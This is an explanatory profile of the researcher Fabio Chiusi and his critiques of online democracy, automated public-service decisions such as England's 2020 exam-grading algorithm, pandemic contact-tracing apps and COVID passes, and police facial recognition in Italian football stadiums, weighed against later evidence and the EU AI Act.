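# Fabio Chiusi on automated decision-making, surveillance and the EU AI Act

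## Fabio Chiusi's career, books and main concepts

Fabio Chiusi, born in 1980, is an Italian technology journalist who became a researcher at AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that investigates how software shapes decisions about people. He argues that governments and companies too often treat social and political problems as technical ones, buy a tool to fix them, and ask only afterwards whether the tool works and whom it harms. He made a version of this argument about online democracy in 2014 and has since extended it to public services, the pandemic, policing, border control and, in a 2023 book on Elon Musk, the future of humanity. He does not think automation is bad in itself, but he wants evidence and public debate before an authority starts using a system. He also wants lawmakers to consider banning some uses outright, including live facial recognition in public places.

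### From reporting to research

Chiusi took a master's degree in the philosophy of science at the London School of Economics and then wrote freelance for La Repubblica, L'Espresso and Wired, according to Poynter's profile *Fabio Chiusi*. He also kept a blog, ilNichilista, which Blitz Quotidiano's *Ti odio su Facebook* described as an almost daily diary analysing the day's conversations in the press and online. He later covered technology policy for Valigia Blu, a collective blog.

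After about ten years of reporting, he moved towards policy. He worked on data and politics for Tactical Tech, a non-governmental organisation, and on the use of AI in newsrooms for Polis, the media think tank of the London School of Economics. According to the University of San Marino's profile *Fabio Chiusi*, the Google News Initiative collaborated on the Polis project, and Chiusi handled digital policy for a quaestor (one of the members who run the chamber's administration) of Italy's Chamber of Deputies in the parliament elected in 2018.

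At AlgorithmWatch, Chiusi managed the *Automating Society Report 2020* and then a 2021 project on automated systems in the pandemic. By 2024 he was managing "Automation on the Move", a project on migration and borders, according to re:publica's speaker profile *Fabio Chiusi*. His job title differs between biographies; the most recent, AlgorithmWatch's staff page *Fabio Chiusi*, listed him as a research associate in May 2026. That page also calls him a fellow of the Nexa Center for Internet & Society, a research centre at the Polytechnic of Turin, but the Nexa Center's own page, *Fabio Chiusi*, lists him as a faculty associate from 2014 to 2025 and now as an alumnus. He also teaches journalism and publishing at the University of San Marino.

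AlgorithmWatch's *Mission Statement* describes its research and advocacy on algorithmic processes that predict or prescribe human action, or make decisions automatically. The advocacy is relevant when weighing the organisation's findings, as is who wrote each part of a report. The 2020 report has four editors and many national researchers, but Chiusi alone signed its introduction, so the opinions there are his, while the policy demands that follow belong to the organisation.

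### Testing the promise of online democracy

Chiusi's *Critica della democrazia digitale* ("Critique of digital democracy") appeared in 2014, soon after the electoral breakthrough of the Five Star Movement, the Italian party founded by the comedian Beppe Grillo and the internet entrepreneur Gianroberto Casaleggio. Under the slogan "one counts as one", the party presented the internet as a way to bypass parties, newspapers and the rest of the political class. The book's blurb, reproduced by Barnes & Noble, describes a wider hope that the people would govern themselves through a social-media version of Athenian direct democracy. Chiusi asked whether experiments had delivered anything like this.

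eFFe's review *Critica della democrazia digitale* (2014) sets out three models that the book examines. Grillo and Casaleggio stood for "hyperdemocracy", in which citizens decide online with as few intermediaries as possible. "Liquid democracy", which the book discusses through the American writer Steven Johnson, lets people vote on an issue themselves or lend their vote to someone they trust. The jurist Stefano Rodotà's "continuous democracy" would have citizens take part between elections as well as at them. Chiusi restricted himself to academic or independent sources and to national projects, leaving local ones aside, and tried to side with neither the enthusiasts nor the pessimists.

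The results were poor, for reasons that varied by country. In Italy, few people used the tools. l'Unità's review *Democrazia digitale* (2014) describes the percentages as laughable compared with what enthusiasts had forecast, even after allowing for technical faults and vote-rigging. Iceland's attempt to write a new constitution with online help from the public ended when parliament shelved the text, and Chiusi doubted that the drafting had been truly collective. In Chile, Senador Virtual gathered citizens' views on bills that rarely became law. The book also covers electronic petitions in Finland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Chiusi blamed a lack of political will and the digital divide, meaning unequal internet access and skills. The illusion that a digital veneer is enough to make democracy work, he wrote, suits those who want to change everything on the surface and little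 underneath.

Low turnout might mean that citizens do not much want to take part in government online. Iceland and Chile suggest another explanation, because people there contributed and the institutions did little with what they received. Staying away is reasonable when contributions change nothing, so institutional indifference may have caused some of the low turnout. Chiusi's remedy relies on the "intermediate bodies" that the enthusiasts wanted to remove, above all parties. Drawing on the political philosopher Norberto Bobbio and the jurist Hans Kelsen, he defended them as necessary to democracy. eFFe, an admirer of the book, thought he sounded nostalgic for them.

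In 2014 most of these experiments were young, and a defender could fairly have said they needed more time. The Five Star Movement's experiment had that time, running from 2013 to 2021. The party's members of parliament had to post draft bills on Lex Eletti, a section of its online platform, before tabling them. Registered members had a couple of months to comment, and the member of parliament could then reply and revise the bill. *The other side of platform politics* (Tronconi and Bailo, 2024) compares all 516 bills posted up to 2020 with the versions that reached parliament, using software that converts sentences into numbers to measure how close two texts are in meaning. Only a few members of parliament engaged with the platform, users' attention to the bills fell over the years, and most texts reached parliament with little or no change, however much users had discussed them.

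This is good support for the 2014 thesis. Tronconi and Bailo know of no more advanced tool for connecting party members with lawmaking, so online participation had a fair chance of changing legislation here. But the study covers one party and one stage of lawmaking, so it cannot determine the value of petitions or other ways of consulting the public.

Chiusi also warned in the book that technologies meant to liberate citizens could be used to monitor and manipulate them. He had already written a free e-book on Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures of mass surveillance. He returned to the danger in 2017 and 2018, when he coordinated a laboratory on digital election campaigns with political parties, regulators, unions, Facebook and Google. Its report, Punto Zero's *Persuasori social* (2020), discussed "dark ads", political messages that only their targets can see, so nobody else can check them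 for lies. The report acknowledged that no proof existed that such advertising had won Donald Trump the 2016 election.

### *Io non sono qui* and the human side of the machine

Chiusi's next book, *Io non sono qui* ("I am not here"), draws on Black Mirror, the British television series about technology gone wrong. Biographies date the book to 2018. DeA Planeta Libri's rights page for foreign publishers, *I'm not here*, lists a 2023 publication date, but that cannot be the date of the first edition, because the sociologist Vanni Codeluppi discussed the book in 2019.

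Chiusi argues that the series frightens viewers because it describes the present. Codeluppi (2019) highlights three of the book's examples in *Specchio nero*. People entrust the search for a partner to dating sites whose algorithms have not yet been scientifically proven. They take up practices that feed an illusory hope of living forever. They also come to depend on the scores and judgements that others give them online. Chiusi adds that the devices regularly fail to meet the expectations they raise and leave their owners alone in front of a dead screen. DeA Planeta Libri summarises his argument as the claim that technological problems are above all human problems.

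This is much weaker evidence than the 2014 book offers. A television drama can make a worry vivid without showing how common the problem is, and of the three remarks, the one about dating algorithms is the easiest to test. But the examples anticipate Chiusi's later research. A person who lets a formula choose a partner, or who lives by a rating, has accepted in private life the kind of delegation that he would soon document in public administration.

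### Technological solutionism

Technological solutionism, an idea from the writer Evgeny Morozov, connects these books to Chiusi's later work. It is the habit of treating social and political problems as technical ones that the right tool can solve. According to the Italian article *Morozov*, the idea grew out of Morozov's earlier attacks on "cyber-utopianism", a naive faith in the internet, and on "internet-centrism".

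In his introduction to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020*, Chiusi calls solutionism the overarching ideological justification for many of the systems that the report describes. He argues that once officials or vendors present a system as a "solution", it seems like magic. The public sees the result, but nobody feels obliged to explain how the system produced it, which makes the system hard to regulate. Anyone who does ask looks like an enemy of innovation, a "neo-Luddite". By then, in his view, the debate has already skipped the question of whether an activity, such as deciding who receives welfare, is suitable for automation at all.

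The same pattern fits the earlier 2014 book, in which citizens distrust politics and someone offers them a platform. It also fits the Musk book. Paura, in *Il problema con Elon Musk e con il lungotermismo* (2023), quotes Chiusi's charge that solutionists treat the future as a problem reducible to calculation. In a 2024 talk with Antonella Napolitano, listed by re:publica, Chiusi argued that adding "AI" to Europe's borders would not "solve" migration and would entrench discrimination.

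Solutionism fits so many cases that the concept invites suspicion. It describes how people justify a tool, and a tool bought for bad reasons may still work. Chiusi accepts this in practice, since his 2020 introduction credits a few systems with real benefits and rejects the view that all of them are inherently bad. An office may also automate its casework because it has too few staff, without having any faith in technology. It would then need more money, and criticizing its ideology wouldn't help. A charge of solutionism therefore needs evidence in each case of what problem the authority said it had, what else it considered, and whether anyone checked the results.

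### Automated decision-making

AlgorithmWatch uses the term automated decision-making, or ADM, for these systems. The definition comes from the first report in the series, AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society* (2019), with an introduction signed by Brigitte Alfter, Ralph Müller-Eiselt and Matthias Spielkamp. Chiusi adopted the term. In ADM, someone delegates a decision, partly or completely, to another person or organisation, which then uses "automatically executed decision-making models to perform an action". On this account, the machine handles the execution, while the decision and the responsibility for it stay with people. The definition also covers "decision support", where software advises and an official signs.

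An ADM system consists of a model of how to make decisions, an algorithm that turns the model into code, the data the code uses, and the whole political and economic setting, including the choice to automate.

Alfter, Müller-Eiselt and Spielkamp give three reasons for avoiding the term "artificial intelligence": it is vague, it suggests a human-like autonomy and intention that they think machines lack, and it leaves out simple rule-based procedures that can still change a person's life.

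A made-up example illustrates the third reason. Suppose a city uses a spreadsheet to choose which benefit claimants to inspect for fraud. Each claimant gets 3 points for every missed appointment, 2 for every change of address in the past year and 4 for irregular income, and an inspector visits anyone with 8 or more. A seasonal worker who missed one appointment, moved once in the past year and has an irregular income scores 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 and gets a visit. A claimant with a steady job and a fixed address who missed two appointments scores 6 and does not.

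This is ADM, even though nobody would call it intelligent, and each part of the definition identifies something worth questioning. The model is the belief that moving house and irregular work are signs of fraud, which counts against poor tenants from the start. The algorithm is a sum. The data are the case files, which may contain mistakes. The setting includes whoever chose 8 as the threshold. If they had chosen 10, the seasonal worker would have heard nothing.

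In this example, the procedure would fall outside the definition if a clerk added up the same points on paper, because nothing would run automatically, although the seasonal worker would get the same visit. The term can also be applied very broadly. AlgorithmWatch says that contributors to the 2019 report often debated whether an example qualified and mostly included it when in doubt. That is sensible for a first map of the field, but a collection built this way can show only that systems exist and what they do, not how common they are or what share of them cause harm. Writing for the American privacy group EPIC, Winters (2022) notes in *What's in a name?* that neither term has a consensus definition and argues for a broad one in law, accepting that users of simple tools might then have to comply as well.

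European lawmakers instead chose the term "artificial intelligence" for the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which bans a short list of uses and places duties on others according to their risk. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its obligations taking effect in stages. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so the benefits spreadsheet would probably fall outside the Act, though EU data protection law would still apply to it.

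## Automated decisions in public services and in the pandemic

The *Automating Society Report 2020* applies AlgorithmWatch's broad definition of ADM to 16 European countries and collects over 100 cases. AlgorithmWatch published it in October 2020 with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. In *Life in the automated society* (2020), slides for the Dataharvest journalism conference, Chiusi wrote that more than 40 people took part, including over 30 researchers and journalists from the countries studied. They catalogued systems and policies by country, and added reported stories and comics to reach readers outside the field.

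Chiusi edited the report with Sarah Fischer, Nicolas Kayser-Bril and Matthias Spielkamp. He wrote the introduction, the Italian research chapter and the Italian story, which is about football stadiums. He also co-wrote the EU chapter with Kristina Penner and the UK research chapter with Tom Wills.

### From exception to routine

Chiusi writes in the introduction that when the first edition appeared in January 2019, ADM systems were mostly experimental and still "the exception rather than the norm". By 2020, little more than a year later, he writes, they affected almost every kind of human activity, including millions of people's access to public services. Their use had grown faster than their transparency. Poland has software that looks for bank accounts involved in crime, and anyone who discloses its algorithms or risk indicators faces up to five years in prison. France has had a law on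 algorithmic transparency since 2016, and Spain has rules on auditing automated administration, but AlgorithmWatch's researchers found that neither country enforced them properly.

Without this information, Chiusi continues, nobody outside an authority can tell whether a system works, and activists can usually object only once a trial has begun, when the system may already have violated people's rights. He therefore wants evidence and public debate to come first. Late challenges do sometimes succeed. In February 2020 a court in The Hague halted SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, because it breached the European Convention on Human Rights.

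In *United Kingdom*, Wills and Chiusi (2020) describe "risk-based verification", software that sorts claims for help with housing costs into risk groups. Claimants in a high-risk group may have to produce more documents or receive a home visit. Two companies supplied such software to about 140 councils. When North Tyneside council reviewed its system, it found that the software gave no explanation for flagging a claim, and that the extra checks turned up no reason to reject any claims and only delayed valid ones.

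The other case is the app through which EU citizens applied to stay in the UK after Brexit. If tax and benefit records only partly confirmed that an applicant had lived there for five years, the applicant received a weaker, temporary status unless they challenged the decision. By the end of May 2019 the authorities had decided 253 appeals, around 91% of them in the applicant's favour. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this figure is a poor guide to the error rate among all applicants. But it does show that the default was wrong for some of them, and applicants had to spot the mistake themselves.

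Like the 2019 edition, the report cannot show how common such problems are. Its researchers were more likely to hear of a system that had ended up in court or in the newspapers than of one that worked without incident. Harmful systems that nobody has discovered are also missing, so the report could overstate or understate how common the problems are. Growth since 2019 is also hard to measure, because the second edition covered four more countries.

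Chiusi acknowledges that the coverage is "far from exhaustive" and that a true judgement of the benefits and harms would need more data. Yet in the same passage he writes that "the vast majority of uses" tend to put people at risk. The report can support the narrower claim that its researchers looked for proof of benefit in many places and seldom found any.

Chiusi says that VioGén, a system the Spanish police have used since 2007 to assess the risk of domestic violence, has helped protect many women, although he considers it far from perfect. A Portuguese system for checking medical prescriptions reportedly cut fraud by 80% in a year, and Slovenian tax inspectors found a similar tool useful. In Estonia, parents receive family benefits automatically, without applying.

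Some of this evidence comes from the authorities that run the systems, and Chiusi's Italian chapter shows why that is a problem. Police in Venice boasted that XLAW, a crime-forecasting program, had predicted 84% of the offences committed or attempted there, but no independent audit was available. The interior ministry admitted that it had no data on how KeyCrime, a similar program in Milan, had affected crime. The Portuguese figure deserves the same caution as the Venetian one.

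### The exam-grading algorithm

Chiusi opens his introduction with students in London's Parliament Square in August 2020, chanting "Fuck the algorithm". The pandemic had closed schools in March and the government had cancelled the summer exams. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, needed another way to award A-levels, the school-leaving qualifications on which universities base their offers.

Teachers gave each student a grade and ranked all the students taking the subject at their school. According to Techdirt's *England's Exam Fiasco Shows How Not To Apply Algorithms To Complex Problems* (2020), Ofqual discarded the teachers' grades for larger groups but kept the ranking. It took the spread of grades in the school's past results, adjusted it for 2020, and assigned the grades in rank order.

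Suppose a school enters 20 students for mathematics, and that in the past 5% of its students got an A, 25% a B, 50% a C and 20% a D. The model then gives out one A, five Bs, ten Cs and four Ds. If the teachers think four students deserve an A, the highest-ranked gets one and the other three get a B. If 30% of the school's students had got an A in the past, there would be six As and all four would get one. A student's own work counts only through the ranking, so the best student in a school that has never had an A will probably not get one.

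On 13 August, nearly 40% of A-level grades in England, Wales and Northern Ireland were lower than the teachers' assessments. Some of these reductions may have been justified, since research cited by Ofqual suggests that teachers tend to be optimistic. The distribution of the losses was harder to defend. Bright students at historically weak schools lost out, while private schools benefited from their strong past results and from their tendency to have smaller classes, where the teachers' more generous grades still counted.

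Ofqual had tested the model on 2019 results, but George Constantinides of Imperial College London told the Science Media Centre that the test overstated the model's accuracy. For the test, Ofqual had ranked students by their actual exam marks instead of using teachers' rankings. In 2020 the model had to rely on teachers' guesses about that order, which were bound to be less accurate.

Outside experts might have caught such problems. The Royal Statistical Society offered to advise, but Ofqual wanted the society's experts to sign a five-year non-disclosure agreement, according to Civil Service World's *Was 2020 a watershed for public sector use of algorithms?* In Northern Ireland, a gap of two or more grades between the model's result and the teacher's automatically led to a human review.

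Within days the government scrapped the algorithm and used the teachers' grades. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm". Chiusi thinks this excuses the people responsible too easily, because "the ghost within it is always human", and those closest to the model largely agree with him. Jo-Anne Baird, who sat on an Ofqual advisory group, said that Ofqual had instructions to control grade inflation and that no better algorithm was available for that aim. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, quotes Baird and adds that the choice of aim was political and that the public learned of it only on results day. Roger Taylor, Ofqual's former chair, concludes in the Centre for Progressive Policy's *Is the algorithm working for us?* that the algorithm was unbiased and followed its instructions, but that the instructions were unfair.

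The case therefore supports Chiusi's point about responsibility better than his point about solutionism. Ministers lacked information, so faith in technology was not their only reason to turn to statistics. They did have alternatives, since other countries moved exams online, delayed them or spaced out the desks. Teachers' grades were an imperfect remedy too, because nothing now corrected for a strict teacher. Chiusi partly recognises this when he writes that a well-designed system could have made grades fairer and easier to compare.

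### The recommendations

AlgorithmWatch followed the introduction with seven demands. Some have been partly met by later EU laws, above all the AI Act and the Digital Services Act of 2022, which regulates online platforms.

| Demand in 2020 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Public registers of the ADM systems that public bodies use | Partly law. The AI Act tells public authorities to register the high-risk systems they use in an EU database, but the entries on policing, migration and borders are not public. |
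| Access to data for research in the public interest | Partly law. Approved researchers can request data from the largest platforms and search engines, but have no similar right against public bodies. |
| Effective audits of algorithmic systems | Partly law. The largest platforms need a yearly independent audit. Under the AI Act, the makers of many high-risk systems assess themselves. |
| Support for civil society groups as watchdogs | No general EU duty. |
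| A ban on face recognition that might amount to mass surveillance | Partly law. The AI Act restricts live recognition by the police, with exceptions. |
| Independent national centres of expertise | No EU duty. The European Commission opened a centre of its own in 2023, mainly to help it supervise platforms. |
| Public education, and debate before an authority adopts a system | No general EU duty to consult the public first. |

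Some of the AI Act's duties may not yet apply. Many other organisations were asking for similar things, so the overlap does not prove that the report influenced lawmakers.

### How contact-tracing apps work

A month before the main report, AlgorithmWatch released a preview, *Automated Decision-Making Systems in the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020). In its introduction, Chiusi contrasts compulsory systems with voluntary ones. China gave people a red, yellow or green code that determined where they could go. Poland made people in quarantine use selfies and location data to prove they were at home. The World Health Organization and the EU wanted contact-tracing apps to be voluntary, and most European governments chose Bluetooth apps that did not record people's locations.

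A phone with such an app regularly broadcasts a random code that changes over time, and nearby phones with the same app store it. Signal strength gives a rough measure of distance. If the owner later tests positive and agrees to share the codes, a centralised app sends the data to a central database, which works out who was at risk so that health officials can trace them. In a decentralised app, each phone does the calculation itself and warns its owner of any risk, so the authorities do not learn who met whom, or even who received a warning.

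Some of the project's researchers doubted that these apps were ADM. They argued in their chapters on Belgium, Denmark and Portugal that a decentralised app makes no decisions, because the user or a health professional always takes the next step. Chiusi included the apps anyway, since a report on pandemic automation without them would have missed the main public debate.

Chiusi had good reason to doubt that contact-tracing apps worked. Douglas Leith and Stephen Farrell of Trinity College Dublin tested the detection rules of three national apps on a tram. The German and Swiss rules produced no warnings, although about half of the pairs of phones were less than two metres apart. The Italian rule flagged about 50% of both the close pairs and the distant ones, so a warning was no evidence that two phones were close. However, the metal in a tram distorts the signal, so results might be better elsewhere.

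Chiusi also cited a review in *The Lancet* that found no empirical evidence that automated contact tracing was effective. The review covered studies published up to April 2020, before most of the apps existed, so it is weaker support than it seems. He concluded that the known facts called into question "the very decision of deploying them in the first place".

### Did the apps prevent infections?

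AlgorithmWatch spent 2021 following such systems in its project "Tracing the Tracers". AlgorithmWatch's review of the early evidence, *Digital contact tracing apps*, found contradictory results. In Ireland, where 49% of the population had downloaded the app, only a quarter of the expected number of infected users uploaded their codes. Australia's app had identified just 17 contacts whom human tracers had missed. But a study in *Nature* estimated that the National Health Service (NHS) app in England and Wales had prevented 284,000 or 594,000 cases by the end of 2020, depending on the method.

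The larger figure came from comparing areas where many people used the app with similar areas where fewer did. The study acknowledges that such areas may differ in other ways. Better evidence came by accident, when a new version of the app in October 2020 sent 2.9 times as many warnings for each infected user. The estimated effect rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8, roughly what one would expect if the warnings were preventing infections.

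The lower figure came from a model that *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) adapted to cover the app's whole first year. The model starts from the number of warnings and estimates how many recipients had caught the virus and how much they then reduced their contacts. Suppose the app warns 1,000 people, and 60 of them are infected and would each have infected one other person. If the warning leads those 60 to halve their risky contacts, the app prevents 30 infections, not counting any that those 30 people would have caused. If they cut their contacts by only a quarter, it prevents 15.

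Kendall and colleagues estimate that the app averted about 1 million cases, 44,000 hospital cases and 9,600 deaths in its first year. The range for cases is wide, from 450,000 to 1.4 million, mainly because nobody knows exactly how people behaved after a warning. The team includes staff of the UK Health Security Agency, which took over the service that developed the app, so an outside replication would be valuable.

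The study also answers one of the strongest objections in AlgorithmWatch's review. Florian Gallwitz, a professor of media informatics in Nuremberg, had pointed out that only 0.9% of people in Denmark tested positive after a warning, a rate he thought one could achieve with dice. In England and Wales, Kendall and colleagues found that the odds of a positive test were always at least 2.4 times higher for users with a recent warning than for others, and 77 times higher at the peak in May 2021. Some of the gap may exist because people with a warning were more likely to take a test, but the warnings were still much better than chance.

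The results do not apply to every country. Luca Ferretti, one of the researchers behind the British estimates, put the impact of Italy's app at 10 to 100 times smaller. Ackermann reports in *Do EU Governments Continue to Operate Contact Tracing Apps Illegitimately?* that civil liberties groups judged the effect in nine EU countries negligible, if any. A research group at Humboldt University in Berlin expected outbreaks to shrink by a few percent at best, according to ROCS's *Digital contact tracing contributes little to COVID-19 outbreak containment*.

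Chiusi's scepticism was thus justified for much of Europe but too strong for England and Wales. He wrote in 2020 that Bluetooth apps would work only with many users and plenty of testing, which fits the difference between Britain and Italy fairly well. He also changed his mind. In the *Tracing The Tracers 2021 report*, Chiusi (2021) titled his summary "How automation did not solve the pandemic — but still saved lives", and the full version cites the British app as an example.

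He still maintained that no evidence showed the apps to be "central, fundamental, or even necessary". Few single measures against the virus would pass that test. A voluntary app that may have prevented thousands of deaths was worth having even if the country could have managed without it. The app was also decentralised, so the authorities did not need to know who had met whom for it to help.

The British result is a problem for his demand that evidence come first. Nobody could have measured the app's effect before people used it, and waiting for proof would have meant losing whatever benefit it had. Governments could have introduced the apps in some areas before others and compared the results, but few planned to. Biometric Update's *We will never know exactly how effective digital health passes were* summarises a 2023 review by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which found that governments had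 launched apps and vaccine passes without a clear idea of what would count as evidence that they worked, so Chiusi was right on this point.

### Other pandemic tools and the fear of lasting surveillance

The project's final report, *Automating COVID responses*, by Appelman, van Brakel and colleagues (2021), covers much more than apps. Chiusi's chapter includes QCOVID, a British algorithm that estimated a person's risk of severe illness. It identified 1.7 million people whom health authorities had not previously considered high-risk, and about 820,000 of them received priority for vaccination. He contrasts this with AI for diagnosing the disease from chest scans. Michael Roberts of Cambridge and colleagues checked more than 300 papers on such AI and found no tool good enough for a hospital to use.

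He worried most that the emergency would make surveillance normal. Universities had begun watching students through their webcams during exams, and one survey found that the share of large employers using tools to track their staff had doubled to 60%. Police in some countries had obtained contact-tracing data. His fear has proved too pessimistic for contact-tracing apps, at least in Britain, where the NHS closed its app in April 2023. But employers and universities have reasons unrelated to the pandemic to keep software that monitors staff and students.

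### COVID certificates

The EU created its digital COVID certificate to make travel between countries easier. The certificate showed that the holder had been vaccinated, had recovered or had recently tested negative. Several governments then required a certificate within their own countries. France extended its pass to more and more activities from July 2021, and Italy required one even for work from October 2021.

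In *Domestic COVID certificates*, Chiusi asked what these passes were for. Governments variously presented them as a reward for vaccination, a protection against infection and a way to avoid lockdowns, and each aim would need a different test. He found no scientific evidence that passes helped avoid lockdowns. French and Italian ministers credited the pass with a jump in vaccinations, but no rigorous study supported that claim at the time. Chiusi cited a review by John Drury of the University of Sussex and colleagues, which suggested that passes would not increase vaccination and might even reduce it.

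Later estimates support the ministers' position on vaccination. Researchers modelled how uptake would have developed without the passes and compared this with actual uptake. By the end of 2021, actual uptake was higher by 13 percentage points of the population in France, 9.7 in Italy and 6.2 in Germany. The model cannot prove that the passes caused the difference, and averages may hide groups that became more hostile to vaccination, as Chiusi feared. But these figures are hard to reconcile with a large overall backlash.

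The travel certificate also did better than the EU's other pandemic tools. The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, concluded that the other tools had not had the intended impact because too few people used them, as Medical Xpress (2023) reported. The vaccination figures do not show whether checking certificates at the door made restaurants or workplaces safer.

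## The case against facial recognition in public places

Facial recognition can identify people who do not cooperate and may not even notice the camera, whereas a COVID certificate worked only if its holder showed it. In 2020 Chiusi investigated an Italian plan to use facial recognition in football stadiums across the country.

The legal term for this use is remote biometric identification. Software finds a face in an image, turns its features into a list of numbers called a template, and measures how similar that template is to others in a database. Someone has to decide how high the similarity score must be to count as a match. Unlocking a phone is easier because the phone compares a face only with its owner's template.

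The Italian police system, SARI, can identify people live or search for them after the event. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, described the live function, Real Time, in *Riconoscimento facciale* (2021). Cameras film everyone in an area, and the software compares each face with a watch-list of up to 10,000 people and alerts officers to a match. The search function, Enterprise, compares a picture with a police database and returns names and photographs in order of similarity. An officer then confirms the match by hand, as Carrer (2025) explains in *SARI Schedatura del Dipartimento di Pubblica Sicurezza e Riconoscimento Facciale*.

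### Cameras against racism

In the 2019–20 season, supporters of Verona, Lazio and other teams repeatedly abused Mario Balotelli, a black striker then playing for Brescia. In February 2020 the sports minister, Vincenzo Spadafora, announced that the government would test and introduce "new technologies" to help the police spot racist supporters in real time, as Chiusi (2020) reported in *In Italy, an appetite for face recognition in football stadiums*. Luigi De Siervo, chief executive of the top league, Serie A, said that face recognition now made it possible to catch the culprits "one by one". Gabriele Gravina, the head of the football federation, had also suggested "passive radars", sensors that anti-terrorism units use to locate the source of a noise. These would find the person chanting so that the cameras could identify them. The sensors could also pick up private conversations in the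 stands, which Gravina himself called a privacy problem.

The federation also had a practical motive. Clubs were liable for their supporters' racism, and hard-core fans used this to blackmail them. When Juventus stopped giving in to alleged demands for cheap season tickets and free drinks, fans sang racist chants to get the club punished. Twelve of them were later arrested. Under the federation's plan, a club that installed the right technology would escape liability. That would have weakened the blackmailers, but it would also have rewarded clubs for buying the equipment whether or not it worked.

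Some clubs had already started. In June 2019, SARI was tested at the stadium in Udine, before the final of the under-21 European Championship, to keep out people with stadium bans. That September, 190 face recognition cameras came into use in Naples. When Chiusi asked the Udine club for the results of its trial, the club referred him to SARI's developer, Reco 3.26, which never replied. The league and the federation did not answer his questions either, and the ministry confirmed only that it was working on "a series of tools". De Siervo nonetheless hinted that every stadium would get the system the police used.

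The pandemic then emptied the stadiums, and masks could make the software less accurate once supporters returned. Chiusi knew of no other country that had tried to identify racists by face and sound.

### Weighing the objections

Chiusi's main complaint was that officials wanted to equip every stadium without any public evidence that the system worked. Results from Naples give the plan only limited support. A month after the cameras went live there, video surveillance helped to identify 32 fans, who each received a €500 fine. But they had broken the stadium's security rules, and Chiusi mentions no racist abuse. He also credits video surveillance in general, so ordinary cameras and named tickets may have been enough. Racist chanting is a harder problem because face recognition can identify someone but can't show whether that person was singing. The sensors would have had to pick out one voice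 in a crowd, and Chiusi reports no test of whether they could.

The errors are better documented. Privacy International's *Moving the Goalposts* (2026) lists more than 2,000 false matches at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, and mistaken identifications in the Netherlands that led to wrongful bans. Privacy International campaigns against the technology. A defender could fairly reply that the software has improved since 2017 and that an officer can check each match before acting.

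But even good software produces many false alarms in a large crowd. Suppose 40,000 people enter a stadium and 20 of them are banned. The software recognises 90% of the banned fans and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other people. Officers then receive 18 correct alerts and about 40 false ones. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alerts but let more banned fans through. Some people would accept 40 short identity checks to stop 18 banned fans, but the checks are harder to accept if the mistakes fall mostly on one group. Chiusi noted that Italy was considering face recognition to combat racism just as evidence of its discriminatory results was growing. If the software misidentifies black people more often, black supporters will face more of the wrongful checks.

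Antonello Soro, who headed the Garante until July 2020, told Chiusi that the live function of SARI had not got beyond preliminary talks, mainly because Italy had no adequate law for it. The Garante had approved face recognition at Rome's Stadio Olimpico in 2016, but Soro said stadiums were a peculiar setting and now advised "further caution".

In April 2021 the Garante issued a formal opinion against SARI Real Time. It repeated that the system had no legal basis, and added that it would amount to mass surveillance, because finding one person on the watch-list means processing the face of everyone present, including people at political demonstrations. Parliament can supply a legal basis by passing a law, but the objection to mass surveillance is the stronger argument for a ban because it would apply even to software that never made a mistake.

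Reclaim Your Face, a European campaign against biometric mass surveillance, considered the opinion a milestone, according to EDRi's *Initial wins in Italy just two months after the launch* (2021). The campaign may have added pressure, but Soro had already described the legal gap to Chiusi before leaving office.

Secrecy is harder to defend. Nobody would disclose the results of a finished trial in Udine. Police have a good reason to hide where the cameras are and what confuses them, because people could use those details to avoid recognition, but that does not explain withholding the trial's results.

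Chiusi also showed how the stated purpose of facial recognition kept growing. According to press reports he cites, plans for a new stadium in Milan included recognising "potential terrorists" as well as banned fans, and software to detect abnormal behaviour such as "loitering". These were only plans, and a supporter could say that a law can restrict the system to people with a ban. Without such limits, a venue could use it against other people. Privacy International describes how Madison Square Garden in New York reportedly used face recognition to turn away lawyers with valid tickets because their firms were suing the venue's owner.

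### What happened at the Olimpico

Media reports said that the Olimpico, which was due to host the opening match of the postponed Euro 2020 championship in June 2021, would use face recognition to check social distancing. A spokesperson for Sport e Salute, the state-owned company that runs the stadium, denied this to AlgorithmWatch, where Chiusi was then leading the pandemic project. *No face recognition at the Olimpico stadium in Rome for Euro 2020* quotes the spokesperson as saying, "There will be no face recognition, and no biometric data treatment". AlgorithmWatch asked for supporting documents and received none.

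A system was installed that year. Rijtano (2026) reports in *Privacy watchdog halted facial recognition at Rome's Olympic Stadium*, an investigation for the Italian outlet IrpiMedia, that Sport e Salute gave the contract to Reco 3.26, the company behind the Udine trial. Rijtano does not say which month it was installed, so the spokesperson may have been right about the tournament.

Whenever the system was on, cameras took seven photographs of each person entering. The system stored them for seven days with the person's name, date of birth and seat number. After a crime, an operator could upload a picture of a suspect and get the closest matches among all the spectators. The Garante's inspection reports do not show whether the software made a template of every face at the gate or made templates only after a crime. If it made them at the gate, the Interior Ministry would have held a temporary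 biometric file on every spectator.

The Garante first inspected this system in August 2024, three years after its installation. In January 2025 it found the system still running, with images from two recent Lazio matches. On 20 March the interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, told the Senate that the technology complied with privacy rules. On 28 May the Garante asked the ministry to suspend the system because it still lacked "an adequate legal basis", and the ministry did so the next day. The Garante's investigation into possible violations was still open in September 2026.

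These events justify Chiusi's complaint about secrecy. The ministry still refuses to disclose technical details or how often the system identified anyone, saying this could harm public order. The technical details might help an offender, but it is difficult to see how the number of identifications would. After four years of use, the public therefore has no figure for judging whether the system was useful.

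Rijtano also uncovered an earlier test at the stadium. At a surveillance trade fair in June 2026, a manager from an Italian company showed a photograph of the stands and claimed that the technology had identified all 22,000 people there to find five targets. A spokesperson for the company's group said this misrepresented a 2014 test, because the software had only compared faces with those of people the authorities had flagged. Even on that account, the software had to analyse the whole crowd to find five people, which is what the Garante objected to in SARI Real Time.

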